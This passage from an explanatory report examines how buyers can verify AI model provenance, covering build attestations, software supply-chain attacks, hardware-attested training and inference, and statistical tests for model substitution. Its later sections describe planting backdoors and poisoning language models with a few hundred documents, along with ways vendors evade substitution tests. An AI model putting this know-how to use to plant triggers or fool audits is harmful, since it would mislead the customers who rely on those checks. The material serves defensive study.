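An attacker who controls the storage could also delete the signature. If the customer's software treats a missing signature as a minor warning, the altered model will still load. Kliukovkin recommends refusing to start the model whenever the signature is missing or the check cannot finish, although this lets the attacker stop the service by deleting a file. He reports that, as of July 2026, organisations still had to set up such checks by hand on the systems that run their models.

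## Can a vendor prove how a model was trained and built?

A vendor can produce good evidence of how it built an ordinary program, and customers can check much of that evidence automatically. Proving how it trained a large AI model is much harder. Researchers have built systems that record a training run and sign the record, but have mostly tested them on small models or fine-tuning. The customer also has to trust someone other than the vendor, such as the operator of the training platform, the maker of the processor or an auditor who repeats part of the work.

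### The record for an ordinary program

In-toto, an open framework for signed records of the steps in a supply chain, provides a common format for build attestations. According to Xygeni's *Attestation format*, a signed envelope contains a statement that names the files it applies to (the *subject*) and the type of claim it makes about them. The claim itself is called the *predicate*.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds. Suppose Fernhill, the insurer's fictional vendor, supplies a SLSA record for the small program that sends claims to Fernhill's model.

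| Field | What it would hold | What the insurer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The program's name and hash | Recomputes the hash from the file it received |
| `builder.id` | The platform that ran the build | Checks that it trusts this platform |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the other fields | Checks that it is the expected kind |
| `externalParameters` | What Fernhill asked for, such as a code repository and a branch | Compares each value with what it expected |
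| `internalParameters` | Settings chosen by the platform | Usually nothing, since it already trusts the platform |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The exact source code and libraries the build used, with hashes | Searches for versions known to be bad |
| `metadata` | A build number and start and finish times | Uses them to find the logs after an incident |

A branch name can refer to different code over time. If Fernhill asks for the branch `main`, the platform records that name as a parameter and lists the exact commit it found there as a dependency. The list of dependencies may be incomplete, because SLSA requires only a best effort from platforms.

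The record is of little use to customers who don't know what it should contain. Under SLSA, the external parameters are untrusted because whoever started the build chose them, and customers should reject values they did not expect. Customers must also decide who may sign for which platform. For example, GitHub can sign for builds on its own service, GitHub Actions, but not for builds on Google's.

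How much a customer can rely on the record depends on the platform that produced it. Version 1.2, the current version of the specification, defines four levels for builds, which SLSA's *Build* sets out:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version of the code |
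| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Changes during the build |

Anyone can forge a record at L1, and forging one at L2 may be easy for an attacker. At L3, a forger would have to exploit a flaw in the platform, which most attackers lack the ability to do. Before version 1.0, SLSA levels ran from 1 to 4 and also covered source code, so a vendor that advertises "SLSA 4" is using an outdated scale.

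### What the records did for Ultralytics

Ultralytics is a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 attackers released four malicious versions of it in two rounds, although the project was already publishing signed records of its builds.

*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains how the attack began. Ultralytics had an automated process on GitHub that ran code from proposed changes to the project, which anyone could submit. The process also had permission to write to the project's build cache, which stores files for reuse in later builds. The attacker proposed a change and used this process to put malicious files in the cache. When the project next built a release, the build loaded those files and produced a package containing a cryptocurrency miner. In August 2024, the project had fixed one of the flaws involved, but it reintroduced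 the flaw ten days after publishing the warning.

According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the build records showed that the first malicious versions came from the project's normal release process, not from someone using a stolen password. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source code or added during the build, and investigators later traced it to the cache. The next malicious versions had no build records and matched no activity in the source repository, because the attacker had uploaded them directly with an old access token that the project had never cancelled.

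The records did not stop either round of the attack. The first packages had valid records because the project's own process had built them. Ultralytics's founder, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. According to the security company Socket, William Woodruff, who analysed the attack, rejected this description because the release process had produced valid records and PyPI had verified them. In the second round, the missing records could have warned customers, but installation tools did not yet check for them. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once the tools check for these records.

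A platform that met Build L3 would have kept the malicious cache out of the release. Many projects still lack that protection. In May 2026, attackers used the same method on a larger scale against TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

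In that attack, malicious code from the cache read a login token out of the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages with valid attestations. The attestations named the right repository, build process and platform, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. Several reports said the packages met Build L3, but SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) puts the attestations at L2. SLSA is defending its own framework, but its L3 requirements do forbid one build from poisoning another's cache.

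L3 gives customers good reason to believe that the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package, but the source code itself may be malicious. On GitHub, projects currently reach L3 by using a shared build process, so customers also have to trust whoever controls that process.

Nesbitt scanned Python projects on GitHub in May 2026 and found 1,348 with the combination of weaknesses that this kind of attack needs. Fewer are probably open to attack, because his tool could not detect every protective setting. The insurer can reasonably ask Fernhill to build its program on an L3 platform. That would cover the program, but not how Fernhill trained the model.

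### Why training is harder to record

In principle, the same form would work for training. The subject would be the finished weights, and the dependencies would include the datasets and any earlier model. The parameters would include settings such as the number of *epochs*, or passes through the data. The builder would be the machines that ran the training. In practice, such a record is harder to produce or use, for several reasons.

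Vendors usually keep their training data secret, so a customer would see only a hash of the dataset. The customer could not tell from the hash whether the dataset contains stolen medical records or poisoned examples. With an open-source package, the customer can often read the source code itself.

Training also has many stages, often at different companies. One may collect the data, another clean it, a third train the model and a fourth fine-tune it. Each stage needs its own record, linked to the record of the previous stage. Fernhill can document how it fine-tuned Basalt-8B, but it can't create a record of how another developer trained that model.

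A large training run may occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Engineers restart it after faults and sometimes change the settings, and the system repeatedly saves and reloads the weights. An attacker could interfere at any of these points, so a record that covers only the start and end of the run could miss the tampering.

Finally, training the same model twice rarely produces exactly the same file, because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. In training, many processors work on parts of the same sum and may finish in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but each step builds on the last, so the two runs end with different weights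 and hashes.

### Training on a platform that keeps the record

One solution is to have someone other than the developer run the training and write the record. *AIBoMGen*, the prototype whose signed bills of materials came up earlier, works this way:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings through a restricted interface.
2. One of the platform's machines runs an approved training program in an isolated container.
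3. The machine computes hashes of everything that went in and came out, and lists them in a signed in-toto record.
4. It writes a bill of materials that refers to this record, signs it, and stores it with the model.

Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the model and its record.

Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code might tamper with the record. They can only use TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for a fixed set of tasks on tables and images. This is a severe restriction, since serious model developers write their own training programs. The paper suggests that protected hardware could later make it safe to allow more of these programs.

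In the paper's tests, keeping the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That was about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. However, the tests ran on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. With a very large model, computing the hashes alone could take half an hour, though that is short compared with weeks of training.

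The paper also describes the platform's weaknesses. The platform does not check the quality of the data, so a well-formed but poisoned dataset would pass, and the platform would sign an accurate record of a model with a backdoor. An attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the training. The platform uses one key pair for all its signatures, so anyone who stole the secret key could sign false records for any model.

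The customer has to trust whoever runs the platform. The paper suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back the platform. If Fernhill ran it, the insurer would have little more than Fernhill's own claims to rely on.

### Training in protected hardware

Another approach relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the processor protects so that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter what is inside. With remote attestation, someone elsewhere can check which program is running there. For a training run, the process might go like this:

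1. The vendor loads a training program into the protected area, and the processor computes a hash of it, called a *measurement*.
2. An auditor sends a random number to include in the final report, so that the vendor cannot reuse an old one.
3. The program computes a hash of the dataset, trains the model, and computes a hash of the weights.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and both hashes, with a key the vendor cannot read. Intel calls this report a *quote*.
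5. The auditor checks that the processor's manufacturer has certified the key.
6. The auditor compares the measurement with that of a training program whose code it has examined.

If the auditor skips the last step, the report proves only that an unknown program produced those hashes. A dishonest vendor could write a program that reports the hash of one dataset and trains on another, and the hardware would still sign the result.

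*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the claims in model cards. For example, a program in the protected area can test a model and sign its accuracy score, so a customer can rely on the score without seeing the model. The design assumes that the vendor controls everything outside the protected area, including the operating system. The design cannot show where data came from before it reached the machine, so the customer needs a certificate of the data's origin from someone they trust.

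A *zero-knowledge proof* could in principle replace the special hardware. It shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs, but it requires a great deal of extra computing. Duddu and colleagues cite a scheme that took 72 seconds for one pass through 262,144 records with logistic regression, a far simpler method than a neural network. At that speed, it is not practical for a large language model.

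*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends hardware attestation to a series of stages. Its software records the hashes of everything that enters and leaves each stage, and signs the record with a key generated inside the protected area. Each record also includes the hash of the previous stage's record, so replacing an earlier record would break the chain. A customer could follow the chain from Fernhill's model back to the training of Basalt-8B if Basalt's developer had also used the system.

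Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system by fine-tuning two small language models and report that it slowed training by less than 8%. They call these tests preliminary, and they work for Intel, which makes the hardware they used. A more serious problem is that developers train large models mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), where support for attestation was still limited. The prototype could protect data on its way to a GPU but could not fully attest to what happened there.

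AICert, an open-source tool from Mithril Security, uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This security component records a hash of each layer of software as a machine starts, from the firmware to the operating system and the training code. According to the company's documentation, AICert creates a virtual machine in the cloud with a known operating system, sends it the fine-tuning instructions, and waits for the model and a signed report. The report links the model's weights to the hashes of the code and data.

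An AICert report shows which files the machine used, but someone still has to read them to find out what they contain. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* therefore goes too far when it claims that developers can use the report to prove they did not train on copyrighted, biased or private data. Customers must also trust AICert itself and the cloud company, which supplies a software version of the TPM, as Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* acknowledges.

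### How protected hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections in trusted execution environments. In a *side-channel attack*, the attacker deduces the contents of protected memory from clues such as how long an operation takes, which memory it uses or how much power it draws. *AIBoMGen* mentions a history of such flaws in Intel's SGX and TDX, the technologies behind Laminator and Atlas. An attacker with physical access to the machine has more options, such as attaching equipment to the memory.

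If an attacker only reads the confidential training data, the record of the training may still be accurate. But an attacker who obtains the signing key can forge reports of training that never took place, and a customer could not tell them from real ones. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, and reports usually include version details that let a customer reject machines without the fix.

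Spoczynski and colleagues exclude side-channel and physical attacks from their threat model and assume that the hardware has no known flaws. That is reasonable for testing a design, but the insurer should worry about physical attacks. If Fernhill, whose honesty is in question, trains on its own machines, it has physical access to the hardware. A report from an established cloud company's machines would be stronger evidence, since Fernhill could not open them up.

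### Repeating part of the run

An auditor can also check a training record by repeating some of the work. In a method called *proof-of-learning*, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data and settings it used in between. For some of these intervals, the auditor repeats the training steps from the saved weights and compares the result with the next saved weights. This does not require special hardware, and the auditor does not have to repeat the whole run.

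However, the auditor might miss a short falsified stretch. Suppose a developer saves the weights 100 times and the auditor checks 10 of the 100 intervals at random. If the developer falsified 20 intervals, the auditor has about a 90% chance of checking at least one of them. If it falsified only one, the chance is 10%. A brief period of training on poisoned examples might be enough to plant a backdoor.

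Rounding creates another weakness. Even honest repetitions of the training differ slightly, so the auditor has to accept results within some margin. A dishonest developer could try to invent a series of saved weights in which each step falls within that margin. A stricter margin makes this harder, but may lead the auditor to reject honest developers who used different hardware.

The auditor also needs the saved weights and training data, which are often the vendor's most valuable secrets. Fernhill might accept an independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, but it probably wouldn't give every customer its claims letters. Repeating the training steps also wouldn't expose a poisoned dataset that Fernhill had openly recorded, because the results would still match.

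Some of this research, such as *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), studies such proofs as a way to establish who owns a model. Evidence that Fernhill did the training might settle a dispute with a rival, but the insurer also needs to know what Fernhill trained on.

| Approach | Whom the customer must trust | Main difficulty |
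|---|---|---|
| The platform keeps the record (*AIBoMGen*) | The platform's operator | Developers cannot use their own training code |
| Protected hardware signs the record (Laminator, Atlas) | The processor's manufacturer and whoever examined the training program | Side-channel and physical attacks, and limited support on GPUs |
| A TPM signs the record (AICert) | The cloud company and the makers of the tool | It supports fine-tuning, not training from scratch |
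| An auditor repeats part of the run (proof-of-learning) | The auditor | The auditor needs secret data and may miss a short change |

### What fully open models make possible

Ordinary software allows a simpler check, the *reproducible build*. Independent parties build the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. If the original build was compromised, its output will differ from theirs. SLSA recommends this as a strong complement to build records, because corrupting one platform's cache does not affect the others.

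Mithril Security's *AICert* argues that even a fully open model, whose developer publishes the data and training code as well as the weights, doesn't allow the same check, because random variation in the software and hardware prevents outsiders from reproducing the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* also describes weights as generally non-reproducible, and concludes that even an open developer needs a way to tie its weights to the published data and code. Mithril Security is promoting a tool for this purpose, but rounding differences do make weights hard to reproduce.

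Some smaller tasks can be repeated exactly. Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" for data-analysis jobs in controlled software environments, but their main example used decision trees to predict cancer outcomes, which is much easier to repeat than training a language model. Liu and Tsai recreated most of the quantised files they tried once they had the missing settings. A customer may therefore be able to verify the final conversion of a model even if nobody can reproduce its training. Repeating a large model's whole training run would also cost about as much as the original.

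Openness is still useful because outsiders can search the published data for poisoned or private material, and can repeat short stretches of training if the developer also publishes weights saved during training. They could train their own version and compare its test scores with the original's, but similar scores would not rule out a backdoor.

### What a buyer can ask for now

Developers do not yet routinely produce signed training records. *AIBoMGen* notes that widely used services such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker produce no cryptographic evidence of how a developer trained a model. Spoczynski and colleagues say SLSA is beginning to see some use for fine-tuning. Maruseac (2025), of Google's open-source security team, presented the combination of model signatures, SLSA records and AI bills of materials as a vision, parts of which are still to be built. A buyer should ask a large developer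 whether it can supply a signed training record for the exact version on offer, and who else can verify it.

The insurer can ask for more from Fernhill, because fine-tuning is a short job that Fernhill could run on a few rented machines. It could ask Fernhill to do the work in a protected environment at an outside cloud company and to supply a signed record with the hashes of Basalt-8B, the training code, the claims letters and the finished weights. An auditor could then read the letters in confidence, check that Fernhill had removed the names, and confirm that the letters' hash matched the one in the record. The insurer would still have only the Basalt developer's account of the model's original training.

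## What can be verified when the model stays on the vendor's servers?

Most leading models are available only as hosted services, so the customer has no files to hash, scan or keep. The customer's program sends a model name and receives text, and nothing in the reply proves which model wrote it (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026). The vendor could save money by answering with a smaller model or a heavily quantised copy. It could also change the model for a good reason, such as fixing a security flaw, without telling anyone.

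Suppose Fernhill, the fictional vendor, now runs its claims model on its own servers instead of delivering the files to the insurer. The insurer can read an outside assessor's report on Fernhill, obtain a hardware-signed report of what Fernhill's machines have loaded, or test the model's answers statistically. Each provides some evidence, but none replaces having the files.

### Audit reports and certificates

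Hosted vendors often offer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls, such as who can log in to important systems and how staff approve changes. The report always covers security, and the vendor can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing accuracy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over several months. The insurer should ask for Type 2 and read the exceptions, where the auditor might report that former employees had kept their passwords.

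A SOC 2 auditor doesn't normally check which model is running or how it behaves. But good controls make it harder to replace the model secretly. If only two people at Fernhill can change the weights and the system logs every change, an insider has fewer ways to do so unnoticed.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains that the certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the rules and processes by which it oversees its use of AI. According to ISO QSL (2026), the standard "isn't a standard for AI tools" and does not tell a company how to build a model. The certificate can also apply to a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The insurer should therefore check that the scope statement includes the team that trains and runs the claims model.

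FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, which lets agencies reuse one set of evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had obtained Moderate authorisation under FedRAMP 20x, a newer and faster route. Agencies can examine the assessment's scope and supporting evidence in OpenAI's online portal.

The evidence mostly concerns how the vendor runs its service. The topics in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) include staff training, access, logging, network limits and recovery from failures. Under the two indicators on supply chains, providers look for supply chain risks and monitor third-party software for new vulnerabilities, but neither mentions model weights or training data. Similarly, the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) set for prioritizing AI services require single sign-on and separation of customers' data,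 but no proof of where the model came from.

These assessments are still useful because a break-in at the vendor would expose the customer's documents. FedRAMP also expects providers to log changes to their services, so a buyer can ask whether the log records each time the vendor replaces the model's weights.

### Attested inference

Remote attestation, which some researchers use to record training, can also cover a machine that answers customers' requests. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design for a vendor whose weights are secret but whose server software is open source. For Fernhill, it might work like this:

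1. Fernhill publishes the server's source code. The insurer, or someone it trusts, reads the code, builds it and works out the measurement it should produce.
2. Fernhill starts the server in a protected virtual machine, which measures the software as it starts.
3. The server computes a hash of the weights it loads and adds the hash to the attestation report.
4. The hardware signs the report.
5. The insurer's software compares the measurement and the hash with the values it expects, and only then sends a claim.

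The insurer also has to know that its connection ends inside the machine it checked. Otherwise Fernhill could show the insurer a report from one machine and send the insurer's claims to another. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) cites a 2018 method that ties the encrypted connection's public key to the attested machine. Someone still has to decide which software and models to approve.

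Anyone can work out the expected measurement of an open-source server, but the expected hash of the weights is harder to get. For an open-weight model, the insurer can compute it from the developer's public files. For Fernhill's private weights, only Fernhill can supply it, so the insurer can confirm that today's model is the one Fernhill named, or the one that ran last week, but not how Fernhill made it. *Attestable Audit* proposes having an auditing program test the weights in another protected machine and certify the scores. A customer could then see, for example, how well the weights with that hash resisted instructions hidden in documents, without Fernhill revealing the weights themselves.

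A correct measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is sound. If the server program Fernhill published copies every claim to an unprotected log, the measurement will still match. The hash of the weights depends on the same code, so, as with a training record, a faulty server could hash one file and load another.

The report may need to cover more than the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system whose report can also link an answer to the input and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Signing a separate report for every request would be slow, so the system hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the result.

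Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much the protected environment slows a model. They ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 processor with and without it. The protected service produced about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests, the more relevant figure for a busy provider, and about 15% less with a single request. They consider this hardware the most robust defence against model substitution, but the customer has to trust its manufacturer. The vendor also has to install the equipment and agree to provide the reports, so a customer cannot add attestation from outside.

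### Comparing the answers

A tester can run statistical tests on the service without the vendor's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents the best-known one, which compares the service's outputs with those of a reference, such as a copy of the same open-weight model that the tester runs from the developer's published files.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies of a model can give different replies to the same question. The test therefore compares how often each kind of reply appears in the reference's distribution, P, and the service's distribution, Q. The null hypothesis, which is assumed unless there is enough evidence against it, is that P = Q for the chosen prompts.

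In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages and asked each model to continue the text for up to 50 tokens (the pieces into which a tokenizer cuts text). They collected an average of 10 replies per prompt from each side. To compare two replies to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the two models, called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is then:

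distance = average similarity within the reference's replies + average similarity within the service's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

In an invented example, two replies from the reference match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the service, but a reply from the reference matches one from the service at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the models were identical, all three averages would be close to 12 and the distance close to zero.

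To check whether a distance of 6 is more than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets and recompute the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. At that threshold, about one honest service in 20 will fail by chance.

The test detected quantised or watermarked versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker when the only change was storing the weights with 16 bits each instead of 32. It caught nearly all swaps between different models, but some pairs within the Llama family were harder. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time, and a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a vendor trying to save money.

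Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a particular model) that nine companies ran for four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. These eleven included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

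A failed test does not show that an endpoint served the wrong model. Replies from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they were also less varied, which a different setting could explain. The test can detect a difference, but it cannot identify what differs or whether it matters for claims work.

### How the tests fail

Later research has been less encouraging about tests that use only text. Cai and colleagues tried several ways to catch a vendor that serves a quantised copy:

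- Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing. The same approach had earlier reached about 98% accuracy between different models.
- Asking the model what it was rarely revealed its size or whether it was quantised. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" also made other models give the wrong name.
- Scores on standard tests barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one general-knowledge test and its quantised copy 77.8%.
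- Model equality testing caught quantised copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, far below Gao and colleagues' median.

A dishonest vendor can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the replies from a quantised copy, model equality testing flagged the service no more often than chance would. The vendor could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to avoid such recognisable patterns. It reports better detection than earlier methods with few queries, but the tester still needs to run an authentic copy of the model.

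Honest vendors can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to various services and to their own copies of two models, with the random choice of words turned off, and the answers never matched exactly. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that text alone can reveal which hardware and software produced it, so a test may be detecting a new processor rather than a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish honest differences in settings from model substitution. Differences in settings tend to shift all of a service's replies a little, while substituting another model for some requests produces a few replies very unlike the claimed model's. The company reports that its test catches low rates of substitution without flagging honest providers, though nobody else appears to have confirmed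 this yet.

These tests are most useful against resellers, because a customer can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that at one of them, both GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from the official ones. *AgentProv* (2026) reports, from what appears to be the same audit, that 11 of 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed an identity check, and that one reseller had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. *Real Money, Fake Models* also cautions that passing model equality testing does not certify a service, because the result covers only the samples tested. A company about to send medical reports to a model should buy it from the developer or an authorised cloud company.

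A customer that already buys from the developer of a closed model has no independent copy to compare the service with. The insurer can save the model's replies on the day it approves Fernhill's service and compare later replies with them. This would reveal many changes, but not whether the model was ever the one Fernhill described.

### Silent updates

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to monitor a hosted model for changes. Before a model outputs each token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers repeatedly sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods.

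The method was first tested on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. It scored the altered model higher than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, against 67% for model equality testing. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146. The main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the values the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to detect changes from the output text alone.

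Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm the changes, and some may have been new hardware or software rather than new weights. They asked some of the providers. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

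### Version pinning and notice

Many vendors let customers *pin* a version, which means requesting a specific release instead of whichever one the product name currently refers to. A pinned name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` includes the release date. Chauvin and colleagues tracked that version from June to December 2025 and detected no change. But customers still rely on the vendor's promise that a pinned name will keep referring to the same model, and they can check this only with tests like these or with attestation.

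Pinning a model's weights may leave other parts of the system free to change. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the system prompt of the Grok model on the social network X was changed in three incidents in 2025. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A customer should ask whether a pinned version also fixes the system prompt, the filters and the quantisation level.

FedRAMP has set rules on what providers must tell government customers. In FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), it announced that cloud companies could notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives the notice periods:

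| Kind of change | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that affects federal data differently, for instance by training on it | At least 30 business days before, with final plans at least 10 business days before |

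An agency may therefore hear about a new model two weeks after it arrives. The examples do not include replacing the model behind an existing name, so the provider has to decide which category that change belongs in. In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change before explaining it. OpenAI says it will use this process as it adds features to its government service.

A private customer gets only the notice of changes that its contract requires. The insurer could require Fernhill to give 30 days' notice before changing the weights, quantisation, system prompt or filters, except for urgent security fixes, which Fernhill would have to report the same day. It should also ask how long Fernhill will keep each pinned version running, because Fernhill pays for the machines and will eventually want to retire the version.

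## Can testing replace missing provenance?

Testing can make up for some of what a buyer doesn't know about a model's origin. It shows how the model behaves on inputs like those the buyer tried, which may be enough to reject the model or to trust it with modest work. Ordinary testing cannot rule out a backdoor, because the tester would have to come across the trigger to expose it. Specialised detectors can sometimes find one, but most of them need the model's weights, and some also need a trusted, related model for comparison.

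### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a broker offers the insurer a claims model and cannot say who trained it. The insurer tries the model on 3,000 past claims, picked at random, and finds no serious mistakes. If the model fails on a fraction p of such claims, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and all 3,000 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that still gives the model a 5% chance of a clean run is therefore:

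(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The insurer can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 0.1% of claims. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit. If the model had failed once, the limit would rise to about 0.16%.

An upper limit of 0.1% on a model's failure rate may not be low enough. An insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year could still see 200 failures, and it would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

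The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the claims the model will handle later, and that somebody notices every failure. If the insurer tests 3,000 near-copies of the same letter, it learns little more than it would from testing one. A hurried reviewer may not notice that a fluent summary leaves out an injury.

A backdoor breaks the second assumption. Suppose the model recommends payment whenever a claim contains a certain odd phrase, and none of the 3,000 test claims contains it. A clean model and the backdoored one would both pass every test, so passing is no evidence that the insurer has the clean one. The 0.1% limit still holds for ordinary claims, but the attacker can put the phrase in every claim they file.

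Guessing the trigger phrase is impractical if the model responds only to the exact wording. One small model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows almost six quintillion sequences of four tokens. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 185,000 years. The search may be easier in practice. Microsoft (2026) found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough. The tester still has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears.

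### What theory rules out

Some backdoors are impossible to find with any realistic amount of computing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for two situations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

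In the first situation, the bank can only send applications to the model and read the answers. The company can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) by having it check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the application. To find an application that the altered model and the original answer differently, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore assumes that nobody can forge signatures, as most internet security does.

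In the second case, the bank also has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result here only for certain simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Detecting the change would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. An accurate training record of the code and data would still miss the backdoor. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company had chosen them fairly.

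The second proof does not cover large language models, so it does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in one from a customer who has the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot hide a backdoor from such a customer. The attacker's training method must be able to learn from labelled examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training will also fail. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

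This is little help to the insurer before it buys, because the insurer has no examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko notes that defenders usually get such examples from staged attacks or incident investigations. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, which an unidentified vendor could do.

### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The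 documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data was used. Fine-tuning is closer to the insurer's concern, since a small vendor may fine-tune on examples from contractors it barely knows.

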